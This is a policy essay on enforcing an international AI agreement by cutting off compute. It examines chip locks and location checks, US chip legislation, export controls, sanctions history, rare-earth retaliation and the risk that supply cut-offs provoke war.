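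A location check alone only shows that a chip has moved. Combined with a lock, it could also stop the chip, because the authority could refuse a permit to any chip whose location had not been verified.

The chip could also require signatures from several governments before accepting a permit, which would lapse unless enough of them signed. If a chip needs three signatures out of five, any three governments can cut it off by not signing. If it needs all five, any one government can. If it needs only one, a single ally can keep a defector's chips running. The number of signatures required matters as much as who holds the keys. There is no prototype of such a system for AI training, and its designers would still have to decide what happens when a government fails to reply.

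### What exists in late 2026

Some of the parts are already in use. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, checks that its basic software is genuine, and can prove to a distant computer which software it is running. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The missing parts are a meter and a permit system that could resist a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the leading chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the locks would become useful between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That could easily be too late, since Scher and colleagues cited forecasts of automated AI research between 2028 and 2033.

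Location checks are much closer to practical use. Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 of the company's processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that American officials could audit where their chips were. This is a start, but the tool covers only a small share of the world's AI chips, which amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, claims in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that there are working prototypes of the challenge-and-reply method on Nvidia chips.

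The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for American chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. The act had not yet become law, but in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes the negotiations).

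Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This could be a challenge-and-reply check, but also a declaration by the company or an audit of the building. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is good, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence beforehand.

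The Act would help the United States find out that a data centre had sent its chips to China, but it would not require chips to have an off-switch, so they would keep working there. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That law would be the first serious step towards a hardware lock.

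### What Nvidia and China object to

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology, that owners could easily fake the results, and that tracking would create security weaknesses. Former staffers described these conversations to the news site Semafor, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia also opposed checks on cloud customers, and in January 2026 its top lawyer reportedly called one such requirement a deal-killer.

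The claim that tracking is technically impossible now looks very weak. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Since then, Nvidia has started requiring some customers to use its tracking tool and is applying the new rule on rented computing.

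Nvidia's objection to off-switches is stronger. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building them into chips "would be a gift to hackers". The risk depends on the design. If chips obey a remote shutdown command, a thief who steals the secret key can turn off data centres all over the world. If chips instead need permits that expire, the thief can only keep chips running that the authority wants to stop. But hackers could still stop everyone's chips by disabling the authority's computers long enough for the permits to expire.

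China's government objects to the United States having the power to shut down chips it depends on. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals for location tracking and claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. The suspicion was unproven, but it gave Beijing a reason to steer companies towards Huawei. Any government whose banks and hospitals run on foreign chips could reasonably fear a remote shutdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also treats the main objection to remote shutdown as political, since many states would refuse to give one authority that much leverage over them.

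A lock that only the United States controls would therefore mostly end up in chips that China doesn't buy. To cover China's stock, the locks would also have to be in Huawei's chips, and Beijing would be unlikely to agree to that without a share of the keys.

### Electricity, fuel and grid equipment

A government can stop a company on its own territory without a lock, by ordering the grid operator to disconnect the building. Batteries keep a typical data centre running for a few minutes and diesel generators for a day or two, and the police can stop fuel deliveries. The government still needs evidence of what the data centre is being used for, because power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips as well as their power use, The Vanguard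 USA reports. With both figures, officials could at least tell which buildings to inspect.

Other states can ask the host government to shut down a data centre, and a small country hosting a foreign company's data centre may well agree. But if the host government is itself breaking the agreement, it will keep its own data centre running, and outsiders have only indirect ways to interfere.

One way to cut off computing that is already running is to refuse to sell the country fuel. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 megawatts. If it ran entirely on diesel, it would burn about 600,000 litres a day, enough to fill 20 large tanker trucks, and a 290-day run would take 174 million litres. A country that imported all its fuel would struggle to get that much under an embargo. But most countries have some domestic coal, gas, hydropower, solar or nuclear power, and the government would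 give the data centre priority. China's 2 million or so H100-equivalents need about 2 gigawatts, less than 0.2% of the country's average power generation, so an embargo would have to cut power to almost everyone else before it affected them.

Imported electricity has the same limitation. A neighbour can switch off a cross-border line within seconds, but few countries depend on a single neighbour for most of their power. When Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland in May 2022, Finland lost about a tenth of its supply but had no blackouts. Small countries with one big supplier are more vulnerable, but even there a single small power station could run a 20-megawatt data centre, which is enough for the invented state's 20,000 chips.

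Withholding grid equipment would work more like withholding chipmaking tools. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers of turbines and large transformers have recently had to wait years for delivery. Refusing to supply this equipment could delay a defector's next data centre considerably, but it wouldn't affect one already running until something important broke. It would also work poorly against China, which is one of the largest makers of transformers. Grid equipment is therefore worth withholding from a smaller state that plans to expand, but fuel and power embargoes look like poor ways to stop a training run and would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

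### Speed and cooperation

The methods differ more in whose help they need than in how fast they can work.

| Method | Time until the computing stops | Whose cooperation it needs | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud accounts | Minutes once the provider acts, up to months if the law allows a grace period | Every provider with enough free chips, and their governments | Chips the defector owns |
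| Hardware lock | Until the current permit runs out, hours to weeks | Chipmakers years in advance, then enough key-holders | Older chips and those made without a lock |
| Local power cut | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | The host government and its grid operator | Data centres in other countries |
| Fuel or power embargo | Weeks to years, possibly never | Most of the country's suppliers | Data centres with priority or their own supply |

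If the defector is a company, its own government can use the first three methods and will usually need only one of them. A foreign government can quickly cut off the computing the company rents, but has to ask the host government for help with the rest.

A defecting state is much harder to stop. Suppose the invented state rents 10,000 H100s abroad in addition to its own 20,000. On the day it announces its withdrawal, foreign providers could close its accounts, cutting its computing by a third. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would have taken about two years and eight months on all 30,000 chips would then take four years on the remaining 20,000. None of those chips has a lock, and the state's government controls the grid. If the state instead withdrew in 2035, after replacing its chips with locked ones, they would stop within a month without the help of anyone inside the country. But it would know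 this before buying them, so a state already thinking of leaving would have a strong reason to keep its old chips.

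## Keeping suppliers together and withstanding retaliation

Most methods of cutting off a defector need several companies and governments to refuse to supply it at the same time, often for years, and all of them lose money by refusing. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025. That is about €10.8 billion. ASML had expected China's share to fall to 20% that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, and now expects it to do so in 2026.

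If ASML refused to supply a defector, the Netherlands would lose billions, while everyone would benefit from stopping a dangerous AI project, including countries that gave up nothing. Suppliers may also decide that refusing is pointless if a competitor will take the order. As more suppliers refuse, the defector can offer more money to those still willing to sell.

A single supplier that keeps selling may be enough to defeat a cut-off. Even Micron, the smallest of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, could easily equip the 180,000 chips that the hypothetical state wants. That is a small order when Broadcom alone ships the equivalent of 2 million H100s in a quarter. In EUV lithography, the Dutch government alone could defeat a cut-off by letting ASML sell, or it could demand concessions from the other members in return for blocking sales.

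But a defector that wants to make its own AI chips has to get past every chokepoint, so the group can still stop it if a supplier at one stage refuses to cooperate, as long as another stage stays closed. If lithography, memory and packaging each have an independent 20% chance of leaking, the chance that all three leak is less than 1%. In practice the chances are linked, because retaliation that frightened the Dutch would probably frighten the South Koreans too.

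It also matters whether the leading member keeps to its own rules. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let American companies sell some restricted chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. Cytera, a fellow of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thought that China would develop such chips anyway, so the United States might as well collect the money. Rostoum, another fellow there, asked why Europeans should give up sales of lithography machines if Washington was selling exemptions. Any denial authority that charged for exceptions would face the same question, and it is hard to answer.

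### Evidence from economic sanctions

Researchers have long disagreed about how often economic pressure works. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, about a third. The third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covered 174 cases and found much the same success rate.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to the use of force and found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concessions demanded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. That reduces the success rate to about 4%. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap between the two counts comes from how they divide credit when a state faces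 both sanctions and military force. Designers of a regime without an army need to know what sanctions achieve alone, which is what Pape tried to measure.

Both counts leave out most threats that worked. If a government gives in as soon as another threatens it, there are no sanctions to count. The TIES dataset, described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), therefore includes threats. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 never went beyond a threat. Some of those 567 threats succeeded, and in other cases the threatening state gave up. If a third of the imposed sanctions worked, the success rate for all 1,412 cases would be between 20% (if all 567 threats failed) and 60% (if they all succeeded). *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that an analysis of the TIES data found threats of severe costs far more effective than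 milder ones.

This is encouraging for deterrence but less so for enforcement. An AI agreement threatens all its members in advance, so the threat has already failed to deter any member that defects. Stopping an AI project is also much harder than the average case in the data. Nearly half the TIES cases are purely trade disputes, and only about a quarter concern security, according to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*.

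The datasets mostly measure whether a government changed its policy, but denying a state supplies can succeed without that. Pape distinguishes sanctions from a "strategic embargo", which aims to delay an adversary's military progress by keeping critical goods from it. By that standard, a cut-off that leaves the invented state with 51,000 chips after a year instead of 226,000 has worked, even if its government never backs down. The low success rates are therefore stronger evidence against O'Keefe's and Belfield's hope of bringing defectors back into compliance than against denying supplies.

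### The Cold War precedent

The closest precedent for a technology embargo is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and ran it until 1994. It had no treaty and no power to punish members. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods and enforced the restrictions through their own laws.

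CoCom's voting rule made it stricter than this suggests. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others, so a single objection could block the sale. Adding an item to the list also took unanimity, so a reluctant member could object before the item was restricted. Requiring consensus therefore strengthens an embargo when members need it to supply a country, but it lets a single member protect a defector when they need it to cut off supplies. The MIRI treaty uses the CoCom rule for sales of chipmaking equipment but the opposite rule for the council's proactive decisions.

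The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, is much looser. Each member decides whether to allow a sale, but adding an item to the common list takes consensus. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* notes that members usually get one chance a year to add items and can take up to three years to do so. Russia is a member, and the founding document rules out targeting any particular state. An authority that had to work through Wassenaar could hardly cut off a defector before it finished a 290-day training run.

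Even CoCom failed to stop some prohibited sales. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the machines' controls. The exporters had described the machines as simpler models that they were allowed to sell, and the allies discovered the deception only after delivery. The American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed its adversaries' technological development but did not prevent them from acquiring technology.

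The United States also tried to go further than its allies. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade European companies to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the ban in November. The allies could not agree on pipeline equipment even though they had a common enemy and the Europeans hosted American troops. Members of an AI agreement will probably find it even harder to agree on cutting off supplies, since any of them might one day be the target of the cutoff.

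### What the supplier states can legally refuse

The United States has four main types of export control. It can require a licence for a particular item, for sales to a particular company, for a particular use or for services such as repairs. Its foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with American technology. CSIS found that the allies could all control particular items but that their other powers were much narrower.

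| Supplier | What it can withhold | Main legal powers | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | A national list, which EU law permits on public security grounds | Can restrict named companies only through sanctions |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and chemicals | A 1949 foreign trade law, used in 2023 to control 23 types of equipment | Company list covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
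| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Item controls and a law against leaking industrial technology | Narrower company controls than the American ones |
| Taiwan | Processor fabrication and packaging | Item controls, some aimed at China, and limits on helping Chinese chipmakers | Narrower company controls than the American ones |

The biggest gap for an AI agreement is in end-use controls, which require a licence based on how a product will be used. Allied end-use controls cover only weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes, with a possible exception for the European Union. They would usually not cover a civilian company training a prohibited model. Members would need to pass new laws before a violation, because passing them afterwards would give the defector time to stockpile.

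On January 27, 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *Japan And The Netherlands Agree To New Restrictions On Exports* relays a report that the parties kept the details secret partly because they feared Chinese retaliation. Japan began enforcing its controls in July and the Netherlands in September, almost eleven months after the American controls took effect. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

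Narrow controls can also be easy to get round. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, and Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to stop them.

The allies' own laws are therefore not the only reason their companies refuse some sales. In December 2024 the United States applied its foreign direct product rule to South Korean high-bandwidth memory, including memory shipped from South Korea. After the American rule of November 2026, TSMC and Samsung reportedly suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for American licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip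 Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, American law stopped some Taiwanese and South Korean shipments within days. That is much faster than negotiation, but it works only while the United States supports the cut-off.

### The MATCH Act

The most important remaining difference is that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies still may, even when they could no longer sell the same machine there (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close this gap. It would also ban sales of immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV, to anyone in China.

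The allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Dutch foreign ministry calls this reach into Dutch exports "unacceptable" and wants to decide licences case by case. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the measure to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, but with a softer rule on repairs. Eastland reports that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, whereas earlier text would have banned servicing outright.

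The repair rule matters more than the sales ban in the near term. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML's chief financial officer has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14% to 15%, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year on 2025 figures. If the five main supplier states shared this loss equally, each would pay about €1 billion a year. Compensating ASML only for lost profit would cost considerably less. The MATCH Act would enforce a common policy without sharing the loss, so the Dutch would bear the cost of a US decision.

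Persuasion has sometimes worked. During Trump's first term, American officials could not legally block the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, so they showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine. This account comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that opposes the Act. Giving up one sale is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a third of a company's revenue, but the episode suggests that members of an AI agreement would be more willing to refuse sales if they could examine the evidence of a violation.

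### Retaliation with rare earths

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them. Manufacturers use some of them in strong magnets for electric motors and missiles. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of three other materials used in chips and weapons: gallium, germanium and antimony.

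In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. By the end of May, the resulting shortages had led Ford, which lacked magnets, to stop a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki to suspend production of its Swift. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products made with Chinese ones, much as the American rule covers foreign chips.

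The United States made concessions both times. In July 2025, after China agreed to issue rare-earth licences more quickly, it lifted restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed in May. That autumn, after Trump met Xi in South Korea, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. The negotiations also covered tariffs, so it is impossible to say how much China's rare-earth controls alone contributed to these concessions. But the United States did loosen chip controls while American factories were short of magnets. An AI agreement would be much weaker if members could bargain away its cut-offs in this way.

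In November 2026 China extended the pause on its October controls, but only until January 10, 2027, when the wider trade truce also ends. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony remains suspended until January 27, though exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the licence requirement for the first seven rare earths is still in force.

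China can also treat members of a supplier group differently. According to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, it is unclear whether Beijing will ease its restrictions on Japan as it has for the United States. To withstand this, a group needs shared stockpiles and an agreement that no member will accept relief alone. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* cites research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, which found that American companies took an average of three years to find a new Asian supplier. If a factory runs short after seven weeks, a stockpile has to cover most of those three years. This is probably affordable for rare earths, because manufacturers need only small quantities, but much less so for everything else that China exports.

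### The Nexperia dispute

Retaliation spread quickly after the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech. In September 2025 the government took powers over important company decisions, saying it wanted to stop Wingtech from moving operations to China. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. About 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

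In early October, China banned exports of Nexperia chips finished there. Less than four weeks later, Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Nexperia's Dutch management meanwhile stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding something the other needed. In November, China relaxed its ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order about seven weeks after issuing it.

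Nexperia has not recovered. A Dutch court had separately removed Wingtech's control over the company and has not restored it. In November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the ruling has no effect there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). A court in Dongguan has barred the sale or transfer of Nexperia shares and other assets. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, partly for building a separate supply chain in China, but Wingtech rejects the claim (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). Nexperia's Chinese half has found other sources of wafers.

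Nexperia's chips aren't used to train AI, and other companies make similar ones. China could still hurt carmakers in several countries by withholding the chips, because carmakers must test a replacement before they can use it. To prepare for retaliation, a denial authority therefore has to find out which cheap parts its members' factories would run out of first, as well as list the inputs to AI chips.

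### Who could cut off the United States?

China has had to build up much of its retaliatory power outside the AI chip industry, whereas the United States already controls several of that industry's chokepoints. The companies that would have to refuse to supply the United States depend on American machines, software and customers. An American company that broke an agreement would be easier to stop if the US government still supported the rules, but a project backed by the government would be difficult to stop.

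South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle do America a lot of harm. SK Hynix and Samsung dominate high-bandwidth memory, and even Micron, an American company, produces much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC makes most of America's AI chips. It has a factory in Arizona, which the American government could seize but would struggle to run without foreign parts and engineers. ASML could also stop servicing the lithography machines in American factories. If all three countries cut off supplies and services, American companies would probably run short of new accelerators within months.

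American retaliation would do enormous harm to the three countries. TSMC gets more than two-thirds of its revenue from North American customers. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all need American tools and software. Washington could cut off these sales and supplies. It could also withdraw military protection, which would be especially dangerous for Taiwan because it buys most of its weapons from the United States. A Taiwanese government seems very unlikely to take that risk to enforce an AI agreement.

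A cut-off would also come too late to enforce a halt. If the government combined the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two days and one of 10²⁹ FLOP in about seven months. Other states would have to agree on the cut-off when the United States needed to buy very few more chips for its project.

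If both sides refused to supply each other, chip production would stall almost everywhere. This would be a disaster for the world economy, but nobody else could easily race ahead of the United States. The coalition might then keep the stock of chips from growing for a few years, but this wouldn't stop anyone from using the chips they already had.

Only China has recently shown that it can withhold something important from the United States and get concessions. Other countries have also tried economic pressure, and the United States is both the most frequent target in the TIES sanctions data, with 103 cases, and the most frequent user of sanctions. But withholding magnets from car factories hurts the American economy without depriving an AI project of supplies it needs, so it can stop the project only if the American government gives in.

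### Could dependence bind Washington and Beijing?

Even if no outside coalition can control the two strongest powers, each might restrain the other without either having to trust a common authority. Under an AI agreement, China could threaten to withhold rare earths if the United States broke the limits, and the United States could threaten to withhold chips, machines and repairs if China did.

The threat works only if a government would lose more from the cut-off than it would gain from a violation. Suppose losing the other's supplies would cost each country $500 billion a year. That should deter a government from breaking the limits for a commercial advantage worth $100 billion. It might not deter one that expected to build superintelligence within a year and then be more powerful than any other country. Mutual dependence therefore looks better suited to deterring ordinary violations than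 to deterring an attempt to gain a decisive lead.

Both governments would also have to reserve the threat of a cut-off for violations of the AI agreement. At present they use the same supplies to bargain over tariffs, so a rare-earth cut-off might mean that talks on something else had failed. A country that had already lost its supplies over tariffs would have little left to lose by breaking the AI limits. Promising supplies for only two months at a time also gives a country little reason to keep to those limits, since one training run can take 290 days.

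Washington's threat is less reliable than Beijing's, because Beijing can withhold rare earths on its own, while Washington needs the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to cooperate or must compel them to. Chatham House argues more generally that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

Dependence also makes it harder to enforce an agreement. A government that fears losing its supply of magnets may overlook evidence of a violation, especially if the evidence is ambiguous. The Dutch government gave up its order on Nexperia after seven weeks of pressure over simple car chips. Fear of a cut-off could deter the state that is supposed to punish a violation just as easily as the state considering one.

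Every use of the threat also weakens it, because the other side looks for new suppliers. According to Mint, companies that have paid to find alternatives may keep them even after relations improve. Washington and Beijing could agree to limit stockpiles and domestic production of certain goods so that they stay dependent on each other, though neither seems likely to accept this after the shortages of 2025. Inspectors could at least watch for a government suddenly buying three years' supply of magnets or lithography parts, since a government that planned to break the AI agreement would probably do that first. However, a government that only feared another trade war would buy the same things.

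## What happens when denial fails

A government with a large enough stockpile can wait out a cut-off, but one without a stockpile may act before its position gets worse. It might attack the states that refuse to supply it, or put every chip it has into one hurried training run. A denial authority therefore has to consider whether a cut-off could provoke the war or the training run it wants to prevent.

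### Why a weakening state might fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that states can still fight because they bluff about their strength and misjudge each other, or because of the commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can hold it to that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while the rival still has a good chance of winning. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

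A cut-off can cause such a shift. Suppose a state and its opponents are disputing something worth 100 points, and each side would lose 10 points by going to war. Today the state has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to it (50 minus 10). After three years without new chips, its chance of winning will be only 20%. Fighting will then be worth 10 to the state and 70 to its opponents, so they will never offer it more than 30. Leaving aside what it gains during the three years, the state does better by fighting now.

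Both sides would prefer an equal split today, but the state knows that its opponents could reopen the deal once it was weaker. A smaller shift is less dangerous. If the state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, a later settlement would give it between 35 and 55, so it could reasonably wait. In this example, the tipping point is a fall of 20 percentage points, which equals the war's combined damage to both sides.

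A state with enough chips can also sprint to finish a powerful AI system. Suppose that success would win it all 100 points, while failure would leave it with 10. If the sprint has a one-in-three chance of success, it is worth 40 points on average, the same as going to war.

The opponents have a similar reason to strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. During a cut-off, the defector would fear growing weaker every month, while the other states would fear that it was about to finish building superintelligence.

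The strength of these fears depends on the agreement. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a cut-off country would fall behind quickly and might prefer to fight early. Under the MIRI treaty's halt, it would fall behind much more slowly and have less reason to fight, but its neighbours would have more reason to fear a sprint. Hardware locks would cause the fastest shift, because every chip could stop within a month. That would leave the country little time for a sprint but give it a strong reason to threaten war before its permits run out.

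The stronger side can end a cut-off, unlike most shifts in power. The authority can offer to resume supplies in return for inspections, so the two sides can bargain over the shift itself. The state still has to believe the supplies will keep coming once it has less to bargain with.

### The oil embargo on Japan

The best-known cut-off that ended in war is the oil embargo of 1941. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, and on July 26 President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and soon it could buy almost none from any country. The Japanese navy estimated that the country's oil stocks would last two years in peacetime or 18 months in a war. In early September the Japanese government resolved to go to war unless diplomacy showed results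 by early October. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor 19 weeks after the freeze.

This looks much like the numerical example, but historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the conflict. Anderson, in *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan* (1975), argued that Roosevelt meant to allow some trade, but that officials below him turned the freeze into a complete embargo by never releasing the money for oil. Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), saw a more deliberate policy, intended partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), traced the conflict to the Japanese army's much older drive for economic self-sufficiency. If he is right, dependence on foreign supplies was pushing Japan towards conquest long before anyone cut them off.

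Japan's leaders had also accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States at a conference on July 2, more than three weeks before the freeze. They had another reason to hurry besides oil, because the navy expected its strength to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, as the United States finished the ships it had ordered in 1940. The embargo probably did more to determine when Japan attacked than to create the conflict, but timing matters a lot to an authority trying to gain time.

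Japan could have regained its oil, but only by making major concessions. On November 26 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed terms that included Japan's withdrawal from China, where it had been fighting for more than four years. The Japanese fleet had already sailed for Hawaii. An authority enforcing an AI agreement could ask for much less, such as stopping one training run and admitting inspectors.

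Oil is also a more urgent need than chips. Japan's stock shrank every day as its navy burned oil, whereas a state with 20,000 chips can keep using them for years. That state therefore has less reason to start a war immediately, but unlike Japan, it might already have enough for a sprint.

### Chip factories in Taiwan as a target

After other countries refused to sell it oil, Japan seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies in early 1942, and by 1943 it had restored about three-quarters of their pre-war output. An invader could not do the same with TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because even if it captured them intact, it would soon need parts, software and engineers from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also remotely disable its machines there.

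Destroying the factories would be a more plausible aim. While China can buy chips from TSMC, attacking the company would harm China's own supply. Once an authority has cut China off, China has little supply left to lose, while the United States would lose the source of most of its new AI chips. The cut-off removes one reason for restraint, and if the other states are still racing ahead, it gives China a reason to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme ways states might sabotage one another's AI projects.

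An attacker might not need missiles to stop Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, so a naval blockade could shut the factories down by cutting off their fuel. The attacker would then be using the authority's own method, denying supplies, against it.

Chips would be only one consideration in a decision to attack Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than TSMC, and an attack could start a war with the United States. Still, an authority that relies on a chokepoint has to consider how to protect it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for the United States to make more advanced chips at home, partly to avoid the risks in Taiwan. Factories in Arizona would be harder to attack, but they would give Washington even more control over who gets chips.

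### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The records of North Korea, Iran and Iraq are less encouraging than the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests. The team, which proposed the MIRI treaty, describes North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology.

| Case | What other states cut off | Duration | Force behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
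| Iraq | Almost all trade, with exceptions for food and medicine | 1990–2003 | A war, naval patrols, air patrols and bombing | No revived nuclear programme, but an invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea | Arms and luxury goods from 2006, most exports and much of its oil from 2016–17 | Since 2006 | Some ship inspections, no airstrikes | Six nuclear tests |
| Iran, before the 2025 strikes | Nuclear supplies and arms, later oil sales and banking | UN sanctions 2006–2015, American ones before and after | Sabotage | Strict limits after 2015, then enrichment close to weapons grade |
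| Iran, 2026 | Seaborne oil exports and access to foreign finance | Since April, with a break of about a month | War and a naval blockade | No agreement by early December |

Iraq is the strongest example of denial working, but military force was involved throughout. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's weapons programmes while the embargo kept it from buying replacements. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and never restarted it. It is hard to say how much the embargo contributed, because the inspectors destroyed the equipment and the war had made their inspections possible.

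The embargo also harmed millions of Iraqis and didn't prevent a second war. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the American and British bombing campaign that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their Protective Actions, and did not return for almost four years. By 2003 the programme was gone, but the American and British governments did not believe it. An authority that denies supplies therefore needs a way to confirm that denial has worked, or its members may use force against a project that no longer exists.

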